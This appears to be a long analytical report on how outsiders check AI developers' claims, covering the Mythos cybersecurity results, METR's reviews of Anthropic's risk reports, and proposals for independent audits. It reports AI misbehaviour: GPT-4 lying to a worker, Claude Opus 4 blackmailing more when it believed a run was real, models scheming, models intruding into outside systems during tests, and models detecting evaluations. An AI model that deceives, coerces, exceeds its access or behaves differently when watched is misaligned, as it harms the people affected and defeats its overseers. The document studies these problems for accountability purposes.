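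Cheap models can therefore find some real flaws in a large codebase if people sort through the results. Nobody has shown that these models can find the hardest flaws, or as many as Mythos Preview did.

### From a flaw to a working attack

AISLE asked its models to reason about exploits but not to build any, so its results provide little evidence about Anthropic's greater worry, the ability to build them. Two benchmarks measured that ability directly by giving each model a known flaw and checking whether it could produce a working attack. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported results for both.

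ExploitBench, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 old flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine with 21 of them. No other model did this with the same tools, though one did it with two flaws when it used its own proprietary software. Mythos Preview completed 157 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks using the intended flaw, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

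Anthropic ran the Claude trials itself and had supported the development of both benchmarks. But ExploitBench's developers checked Anthropic's results and transcripts, and a program did the scoring. These safeguards would have made it hard for Anthropic to fake a gap of 21 to zero.

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Most of the benchmarks measure exploits. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead.

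Epoch AI was less certain about finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities made public in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. The increase coincided with both the arrival of Mythos Preview and Anthropic's $100 million in credits. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

### What partners and maintainers confirmed

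Mozilla's evidence is unusually good because its engineers had to repair every flaw they counted. They rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating doesn't mean an attacker could take over a computer, because Mozilla seldom builds exploits to check, and an attacker usually needs several flaws to get through Firefox's layers of protection. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Mozilla said an elite human researcher could have found every flaw it had seen. That is consistent with Anthropic's claim that the model surpassed all but the most skilled people.

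Anthropic contrasted the 271 flaws with the 22 that Opus 4.6 had found for an earlier version of Firefox. The comparison exaggerates the difference between the models, because Mozilla had meanwhile built its own system to direct the models, remove duplicates and test suspected flaws. Mozilla credited both the better models and the better system, and had already found an "impressive amount" of flaws with Opus 4.6.

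The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had a different experience. Other AI tools had searched curl's code before Mythos Preview did. In the post *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes that the model's report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities and that his team accepted one, which was of low severity. He dismissed the launch as a marketing stunt. A single, heavily examined program can't show how the model performs elsewhere, but the result suggests that earlier tools had left little for it to find in curl.

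In September, an Anthropic researcher using the company's OSS Scanner, a service for open-source projects, reported a flaw in curl. Stenberg's team rated it high severity, a rating it had given to only two others since 2021, and brought forward the next release. In November, the service reported 45 more supposed vulnerabilities. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team accepted five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and dismissed four. Stenberg considered the reports high in quality but thought the service labelled too many bugs as vulnerabilities. Anthropic doesn't seem to disclose which model the service uses, so these results may not come from a Mythos model.

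Anthropic's own figures for more than 1,000 open-source projects also suggest that the model overstated the severity of its findings. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that human experts had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) covers a larger sample of 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical, most of them checked by outside security firms. The reviewers judged 1,587 to be real but only 1,094 to be high or critical, which means they downgraded 31% of the real ones. Even so, finding more than a thousand serious flaws in a few months is remarkable.

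Anthropic projected from this sample that the model had already found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source software. The projection assumes that the unchecked findings are as likely to be valid as the checked ones. If the reviewers began with the most convincing findings, the true number is lower.

Schneier thought it strange that maintainers had patched so few of the flaws. In May, Anthropic knew of fixes for only 75 of the 530 serious ones it had reported. It explained that most reports were recent, that some fixes go unannounced, and that overworked volunteers had asked it to slow down. Stenberg's account supports the last point, since curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July so they could rest.

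The other explanations have become less convincing with time. Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws by 22 May (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November, it had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629 of those flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Even if all those fixes were for flaws disclosed by May, about 60% of the May group would still have had no known fix more than five months later. The exact share is uncertain, partly because some reports were duplicates, which led Anthropic to lower three of its totals in November (Anthropic, 2026, *About this dashboard*).

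The shortage of fixes weakens the case for the project more than the case for withholding the model. Anthropic wanted the project to give defenders a head start before other developers' models caught up. Companies such as Mozilla, which could assign more than 100 people to the work, benefited from the head start, but many volunteer projects got a list of problems they haven't had time to fix.

### Which claims held up

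Anthropic's claim about exploits has the strongest support. The benchmarks show a large improvement over earlier models, and the British test results are consistent with this. The model also found many serious flaws in software that experts had examined for years.

Anthropic exaggerated the severity of the flaws, and its announcement made the ability to find them seem rarer than it was. By May the company conceded that many publicly available models could find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones. AISLE exaggerated how common the ability was when it claimed that models had recovered much of Mythos Preview's analysis, because they had only recognized a flaw in a function already selected for them.

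Other claims are still impossible to check. Anthropic reported in May that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Much of the software belongs to the partners, and most of them have published no breakdown like Mozilla's. No one can establish what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model in April, either. GPT-5.5 caused no known catastrophe, but it was much weaker than Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

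On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards to release such a model to the public. Less than three weeks later it released Claude Mythos 5, which was modestly better at cybersecurity tasks. Epoch AI still treated wide availability of such abilities as hypothetical. Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for access to Mythos 5.1 with fewer of the filters that block cybersecurity requests. This was consistent with Anthropic's aim, stated from the start, of eventually offering such models at scale, but the restriction now works largely as a way of vetting customers.

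Wider access should make it possible to settle whether Mythos models are much better at finding flaws. A team without a stake in the answer could give a Mythos model and a cheaper one the same budget and the same unfamiliar code, then have the software's maintainers judge the reports without knowing which model wrote each one.

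## Outside reviewers of developers' claims: from GPT-4 to METR's 2026 review

Anyone can compare models on the market, but outsiders need the developer's permission to test a model before its release or to check what a company writes about a model it keeps for itself.

An outside review gives the developer expert help and lets it tell customers and regulators that outsiders have examined the model. The tester gets to study a model that few others can, and perhaps to have faults fixed before release. But the developer usually decides how long the tester has, which version the tester sees, what must stay confidential and whether the company reviews the text before publication. People who doubted Cisco's result could download DeepSeek R1 and attack it themselves, but they cannot do that with an unfinished model on a company's own servers. Readers therefore depend on the tester's account and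 on the terms under which the tester wrote it.

### GPT-4 and the hired worker

OpenAI gave more than 50 outside experts access to GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In the system card, the company noted that taking part did not mean endorsing its plans. The warning was useful because readers who see that fifty experts were involved may well assume that they approved.

A team of testers at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, which later became METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and acquire resources without help. The team found it ineffective at this, but had tested earlier versions and couldn't train the model further for the task. The version OpenAI released could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, so the reassuring result applied to a weaker model than the one customers got.

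Most people who have heard of the test know a different part of it, the story about the hired worker, which Summerfield and colleagues criticised. GPT-4 needed the worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and lied to the worker about its eyesight. The lie is decent evidence that GPT-4 would deceive someone to finish a task. But a researcher operated the hiring website for it, so the story is no evidence that it could manage such a task alone, which was what the testers wanted to know.

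### Short tests and partial views

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, a November 2024 paper by Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, gives four reasons for using outside testers: to discover new risks, to stress-test safeguards, to bring in specialist knowledge and to get an independent assessment. Outsiders testing GPT-4o's voice mode, for example, found cases where it unexpectedly imitated the user's voice.

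In the process the paper described, OpenAI chooses the participants, decides which versions they see and writes their instructions. This works well for finding faults the company wants to fix, but less well for an independent assessment, because the company being assessed makes most of the choices that could shape the result. The paper acknowledged that findings go out of date as models change, and that early access can favour participants whose own research or business benefits from it, which gives them a reason to want another invitation.

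Testers have been fairly open about what their terms of access prevented. Apollo Research, a British organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour, tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024 but saw only another model's summaries of o1's private reasoning. It thought its figures probably understated how often o1 reasoned deceptively. METR could not confidently set an upper limit on the abilities of o1-preview in the time it had. A reassuring claim needs that limit, because the public wants to know what a model can't do. METR described its April 2025 test of o3 as "conducted in a relatively short time", and it used only simple software to let the model act as an agent.

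OpenAI shared more sensitive information with METR for GPT-5, in August 2025. METR disclosed that, in return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's report.

Developers sometimes publish unwelcome advice from outside reviewers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 included Apollo's recommendation against releasing an early version of the model, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so readily. But Anthropic could add that it had since changed the model, so publishing this advice tested its candour less than publishing a recommendation against the finished model would have.

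By 2026, longer access alone would not solve the problem. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but couldn't set an upper limit, because too few of the tasks were hard enough. With the help of a small amount of information from Anthropic, it concluded that the model was roughly in line with the existing trend. For Mythos 5.1 that September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. As models become too capable for outside reviewers' tests to measure, reviewers depend more on what the developer chooses to tell them.

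### The claim that risk was low

Anthropic regularly publishes reports on whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe. It began in October 2025 with a trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which put the risk from its models at "very low" but not fully negligible. METR read unredacted drafts and agreed.

The August 2026 edition is 186 pages long and covers models that existed on 15 July, including one that Anthropic used only internally. One section covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low", and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) attributed the change to recent incidents in which Anthropic's models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. The section is about catastrophic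 harm, although the article described the category as covering "smaller hazards".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its argument in eight steps. Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, and that their known misalignment would do little harm. It then argues that severe misalignment it has failed to notice is very unlikely to affect all of a model's behaviour, and that misalignment confined to particular situations would probably do little harm. It next argues that safeguards such as monitoring should catch much of what remains. In the last two steps, it argues that it has considered the right threats and that nobody has deliberately given the models bad aims.

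Anthropic considers its safeguards "likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model is misaligned in ways the company knows about, or only in some situations. It considers them only "somewhat likely" to do so if unnoticed misalignment affects all of a model's behaviour. The case therefore relies heavily on evidence that no such misalignment exists.

### What METR concluded

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which its three reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), called "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal version of the report, so they checked an argument and made no new attack on a model. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. After the company commented, the reviewers made minor changes but did not change their conclusions.

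They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to safeguards or to training that makes models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

A simplified calculation shows why the reason matters. Suppose the risk is the chance that a model is dangerously misaligned multiplied by the chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe. Company A can't rule out a 10% chance of misalignment, but its model would succeed in causing a catastrophe only 1% of the time. Company B has excellent evidence that the chance of misalignment is 0.1%, but its model would certainly succeed. Both face a risk of 0.1%. If Company A's next model would succeed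 30% of the time, its risk rises to 3% even though the model's aims haven't changed, while Company B's risk stays at 0.1%.

METR judged Anthropic to be more like Company A, so METR's agreement that the risk is low could go out of date quickly. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 by the time the review appeared. Quoting only "METR agrees that the risk is low" would be accurate but would leave out most of what a customer or legislator needs to know. A heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes both METR's conclusion and its doubts about the method: "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low".

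### What the public version left out

The internal report contained examples, withheld from the public one, that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since describing what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. Evolv made a similar argument for hiding its knife score, but in this case an outsider could tell the public that the withheld evidence was unfavorable, although readers still can't judge how bad the examples were.

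A second pair of METR publications, on 5 November, raised the same problem on a larger scale. They concerned how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. The company treats a doubling of the pace of progress as an early warning that AI might begin to improve itself faster than people can manage. In the public report, Anthropic described the speed-up as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

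*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure of this in the version it kept private. Its central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

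METR had the stronger argument. If the 1.97 could be wrong by 10% in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 2.2, and nobody could say with any confidence whether it was above or below 2. "Not yet by a factor of 2" accurately reported the central estimate but hid a doubt that Anthropic had put in writing. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but they disagreed with the public report about the early warning threshold and came closer to the private report, because they thought the models had plausibly crossed it by July.

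For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw far more than the risk report, and Anthropic used its right to redact. METR discloses near the top that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason when the subject is how to build AI faster, but a company protecting its lead would also give it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

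A few weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had explained in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* why a verdict without evidence is unsatisfactory even from a reviewer everyone trusts. Auditors can verify a company's accounts because accountants have settled rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. It is also hard to tell whether training has merely taught a model to do well on the tests. If reviewers publish only their judgements, other researchers can't find the mistakes in them or work out better methods. Her argument applies well to the November assessment because a second opinion is especially useful when evidence is ambiguous, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

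### What lets a reviewer disagree in public

METR is a nonprofit, and its agreement for the Mythos 5.1 test was unpaid. That removes the most obvious pressure, though a reviewer who takes no money can still fear losing access. The contract matters at least as much, and METR's rights varied widely within about two months:

| METR's work on Anthropic in 2026 | What METR saw | What Anthropic could do to the text |
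|---|---|---|
| Test of Mythos 5.1, September | Company information, and the model for ten business days | Review and edit it, with METR approving the final version |
| Misalignment review, October | The internal risk report | Veto it or redact any part; it redacted nothing |
| Research speed-up, November | The private risk report and extensive other data | Redact non-public information; it removed most of the best evidence |

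The lack of redactions in the October review is weak evidence that it was the most open, because METR had seen the least confidential material for it and could state its criticisms without revealing much of that material. The November contract was better for METR in one important respect, because it let METR disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Under the October terms, Anthropic could have stopped publication altogether, so METR was an external tester for that review but not a fully independent one, even though Anthropic never used its veto.

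Anthropic had announced new terms on 15 October, under which it would give a METR team access similar to an employee's and METR would publish its results. The team has six members, and Anthropic has no veto over their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The second condition is difficult for people who work inside a company to meet, and the METR team uses hardware and office space that Anthropic provides.

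A reviewer can also protect itself by publishing its drafts. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". When Anthropic prepared to correct its report, METR updated the review, then published both versions and recommended the original. Readers can therefore see what changed, whereas Evolv's changes to the NCS4 report on its scanner were revealed only through a records request.

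Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objected that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with connections like these would have to withdraw from an audit.

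People also move between Anthropic and METR. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) announces its author's move to METR. A former insider knows where to look for problems, and Benton is willing to criticise the industry in public, but friendships with former colleagues could make a harsh verdict harder to write.

Gyges is right that METR has no authority to stop a release. The suspicion that METR would go easy on Anthropic has less support. METR criticised the company's evidence in May and October and questioned a central claim in November, and its approval would soon lose its value if it became known for approving everything. It also doesn't depend on one company's goodwill, since its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. However, backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* notes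 that each company could approve which of its non-public evidence METR used.

In all four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports from October 2025, May 2026, October 2026 and November 2026, METR accepted the company's overall conclusion. This could be because the risk really was low each time, or because METR felt free to criticise methods but not conclusions. We can't tell which until METR reviews a claim that it thinks is wrong.

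Preparing for an outside review can reveal problems a developer missed, whatever the reviewer concludes. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, staff collecting transcripts to give to METR found a fourth incident in a group that the search had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

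### When the model suspects a test

Better contracts can't fix the problem that a model may behave better when it recognises a test than it would in real use. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often in runs it described as real than in runs it described as evaluations.

Models' ability to notice when they are being tested has become a practical obstacle for reviewers. In early 2026, Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model remarked so often on being tested that Apollo didn't expect to learn much without substantial further experiments. METR's (2026) main disagreement with Anthropic's sabotage report on that model concerned the same problem. In its August report, Anthropic listed as a limitation that its models might notice tests more often than it believed.

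The UK AI Security Institute later reported that, in one of its own tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026).

Suppose a reviewer runs 200 such tests and sees no misbehaviour. By the rule of three, the true rate is probably below about 1.5%. But if the model suspected a test in 96% of the runs, it was unsuspecting in only eight. Seeing no misbehaviour in eight runs is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to 31%. If the model behaves differently whenever it suspects a test, the 31% limit is the relevant one for real use.

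That is the pessimistic reading, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and still act as it otherwise would. The 96% figure doesn't measure how often the thought changed the model's behaviour. A model may also suspect a test without writing it down, so even the eight remaining runs are doubtful.

More testing time helps only a little. Ten times as many runs would leave 80 in which the model voiced no suspicion, and the upper bound would fall to about 4%, but if a later model voiced suspicion in every run, none would be left. Reviewers could learn more from records of ordinary work, where there is no test to notice, but only the developer has those records, so reviewers need its permission to read them.

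## Proposals to separate the test from the wanted result

In many industries, companies choose and pay their own inspectors. Critics have long suspected that this makes the reports more lenient, but a single case can't prove it, because nobody knows what a differently chosen inspector would have written. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat allowed that comparison.

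### Pollution audits in Gujarat

A court ruling in 1996 required highly polluting plants in Gujarat to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visited each plant in three seasons, measured pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. The plant hired and paid the auditor. As safeguards, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for misreporting.

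*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were therefore evidently skipping some measurements.

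The researchers and the regulator randomly chose about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to use a new audit system for two years. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the auditor reported. Technical staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned more.

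Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported readings as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), mostly at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report.

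Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of 34 in the second year). Comparing each firm's audits under one system with its audits under the other gave the same result, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

The experiment changed four things at once, so Duflo and colleagues could not separate their effects. They argued that each part supports the others. Without the repeat visits, a plant could pay its assigned auditor on the side for a good report. Auditors would still win business through a reputation for leniency if they were not assigned at random. Most proposals for AI adopt only one or two of the parts, so they may achieve much less.

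### Sponsored drug trials

Medicine offers broader evidence, though weaker evidence about cause. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review, drew on 75 papers that compared manufacturers' studies of drugs and medical devices with studies by other sponsors. The manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 studies by other sponsors found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 manufacturers' studies would. The manufacturers' studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51), and their conclusions agreed with their own results less often (risk ratio 0.83).

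The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier review of 30 papers, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, found an odds ratio of 4.05, which would raise the number of favourable studies from 50 in 100 to about 80.

Neither review found that sponsored studies were badly run. In the Cochrane review, they did about as well as other studies on standard checks of method, and better on blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who gets which treatment. The earlier review suggested two other explanations for the difference: companies may compare their product with an unsuitable alternative, much as Enkrypt AI chose whichever rival gave the largest ratio, and unfavourable studies may go unpublished. A third possibility is that companies pay for trials of products they already have good reason to believe in. In that case, part of the difference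 would not be bias.

### What carries over to AI

AI testers who hope for another contract, or another early look at a model, have a similar incentive to Gujarat's auditors.

Red-team results are harder to re-check than chimney emissions, however. The colleges in Gujarat measured the same pollutants as the auditors, at the same places and with the same methods, so a pattern of large gaps pointed to false reporting. But two honest red teams can find different faults in the same chatbot. Re-checking would work better for the fixed parts of a test. A second tester could repeat a random fifth of the attacks on the same version of the model and score the answers again.

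Gujarat also had more auditors to choose from, with 42 firms auditing plants in the study's first year. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimated that specialised organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff testing the safety of frontier AI, the most capable systems. Assigning auditors at random achieves little if only two teams have the right expertise.

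Gujarat's regulator also had the power to close a plant that failed to submit an audit, whereas most AI developers can still turn away a tester they dislike or withhold what the tester needs to see. Some governments, however, have begun to require outside audits.

### Who chooses and pays the tester

The AI proposal closest to Gujarat's pool is *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025). Leading developers would pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period with one company. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the spending levels they cite, that would be roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, which they compare to the fees that large listed companies pay financial auditors.

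Developers would still have some influence under a fund. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to provide the initial money, so the companies being tested would help set up the fund. If membership were voluntary, a company could leave after a harsh report. It could also accept the assigned assessor but give them an old version of the model or too little time to test it.

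Brundage and colleagues proposed a full auditing system. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched a nonprofit called AVERI the same month to promote such audits. Under the proposal, auditors would check a developer's safety claims against non-public evidence, including staff interviews and records of model training. They would disclose financial ties, keep consulting separate from auditing, and wait for a set period before moving to or from a company they audit. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would inspect their work and could withdraw their accreditation. It might also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, which would resemble the repeat visits in Gujarat.

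Brundage and colleagues wrote that an auditor's fee should never depend on the result, but that an auditor on a fixed fee might still soften a report to win the next contract. They considered regulators' funds, industry levies and payment by insurers, who have a financial reason to want accurate estimates of risk. However, an insurer cares mainly about the losses it covers, so a developer could narrow the audit by leaving a danger out of the policy. Brundage and colleagues thought there was too little evidence to recommend any of these models, but wanted progress towards one by the end of 2026.

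As of November, developers still controlled the terms of outside evaluation, whether they invited the evaluators or hired them, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

The people who propose more auditing often work for organisations that would do it, which is a reason to question how much they recommend. *Frontier AI Auditing* has contributors who work for METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators, and Kalkar and Chowdhury work for the evaluation company Humane Intelligence. But good independent evidence from Gujarat supports their concern about payment.

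### Who counts as independent

Evaluators have also tried to agree among themselves on conditions for their work. In December 2025, METR, RAND, AVERI and five other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum, which recommends a standard called AEF-1. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, AEF-1 requires that payment not depend on the result and that evaluators be free to choose their methods. It also requires them to disclose conflicts of interest, limits on their access and restrictions on what they can publish.

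Proposals differ on whether auditors may own shares in the company they evaluate. Kalkar and colleagues recommend guidance by Conrad Stosz (the lead author of AEF-1) and others that excludes anyone who owns such shares or whose immediate family does. Brundage and colleagues would apply a ban only to lead auditors and let other team members take part if they disclose their shares. A complete ban might leave too few auditors, because many of the people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that build them.

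Developers have accepted some of these ideas. OpenAI has published extracts from its agreements with outside testers. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends written terms for such arrangements and suggests rotating the evaluators so they don't grow too close to the company. It also warns that a developer with too much control over evaluators' notes could undermine their independence.

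A sponsor can follow these rules and still choose the independent tester whose usual methods are least likely to expose its product's faults. Disclosing a restriction on publication also leaves it in place. Some ties don't involve money, and Kalkar and colleagues point out that evaluators and developers' staff often share social circles and beliefs about which risks matter.

Kalkar and colleagues borrow one remedy from forensic science, where laboratories take proficiency tests. They suggest mixing such tests into evaluators' routine work without telling them which cases are real. In AI, an oversight body could give an evaluator a model with a planted fault and check whether the evaluator reports it. This would measure the evaluator's performance directly, regardless of its personal or financial ties, but someone would have to build convincing faulty models.

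The proposals would also forbid evaluators from selling repairs or advice to the companies they evaluate. A security firm could then test a developer's model or sell that developer a filter, but not both.

### Permission to test and to publish

Many researchers test public chatbots without an invitation. Their attacks may break the terms of use, so the developer can close their accounts or threaten legal action. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that developers voluntarily offer a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal one is a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow established rules for reporting security flaws. The technical one is a promise not to close their accounts for this testing.

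When the proposal appeared, Meta and Anthropic offered protection but kept the right to decide what good faith means. The proposal rejects that arrangement. A neutral judge could have settled the dispute over whether Cathedral broke the rules of Anthropic's programme.

Brundage and colleagues support safe harbours for testers who report flaws responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. The main drawback is that attackers may pose as researchers, so a developer would have to investigate before closing an account. A developer that wanted to avoid bad publicity could also write a narrow safe harbour, which might protect people who test whether its chatbot will help with weapons but not people who test how it treats teenagers.

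Researchers who find a flaw also need a way to report it. Software companies often have coordinated disclosure policies, under which the finder reports a flaw privately and waits before publishing it. Brundage and colleagues want AI developers to provide similar channels for reporting a wide range of harms and to promise not to retaliate.

The practice needs some changes for AI. One jailbreak may work on several companies' models, so a finder who tells only one developer leaves the others exposed, while telling all of them makes a leak more likely. Developers also can't always repair a model as cleanly as a line of code. A developer that wants to hide a flaw can declare it outside the policy or offer a reward for silence. A fixed publication deadline prevents endless delay, but it doesn't help a finder who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

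### What a report should contain

Feffer and colleagues (2024) ended their survey with a list of questions for organisers. The questions to answer before a test cover which version of the system the team will attack, what threat the team is considering and who will be on the team. Later questions cover the team's resources and methods, who will see the findings, and whether the repairs worked. Answering them takes little extra work, because a competent organiser has to make most of these decisions anyway. But answering is voluntary, and a sponsor can be vague where an answer would be embarrassing.

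McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a stricter standard that applies only to reports on tests of dangerous abilities in chemistry and biology. Developers would report what each test measures, how they ran it and how the results affected decisions. The proposal came from researchers at METR, SecureBio, GovAI, Stanford and elsewhere. A complete report makes a weak test easier to recognise, but a reporting standard can't make a developer run a better test or prevent it from choosing not to run the most revealing one.

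Developers have begun to write their own guidance. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends how to design outside tests. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the company says reports of such tests should disclose the system, its tools, the methods for drawing out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. These details would have helped readers of Cisco's report on DeepSeek R1, which did not state the number of attempts per request.

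OpenAI's summary leaves out the tester's conflicts of interest. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* includes them in its minimum list of information to share, along with the intent of the measurement. A reader needs both to judge whether someone wanted a particular result.

### Fixing the goal in advance

Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop at which Chowdhury criticised the practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". A company that does both can adjust the standard after seeing the score. Pre-registration makes such a change visible. It is an accepted practice in the sciences, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it for audits.

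The pass mark is the most important part of the plan to set in advance. Evolv's criterion for knives had no required detection rate, so a reader who learned that the scanner had caught 58% of knives couldn't tell whether it had passed. The plan should also state when the test will stop, as GAO did by limiting testing to 24 working hours per chatbot. And it should commit the tester to publishing every run, so that the sponsor can't pick the best one.

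Some of these proposals are already in use. *Narration-of-Thought* registered a prediction before it reran Anthropic's blackmail scenarios, and Gray Swan promises to publish every result from its public tracker. Both cases involve outsiders testing other companies' models. A developer that pre-registers a test of its own product takes a greater risk, because it may have to announce a failure just before a launch. Writing the plan also takes time, and a team with little experience of a new product may choose a foolish pass mark.

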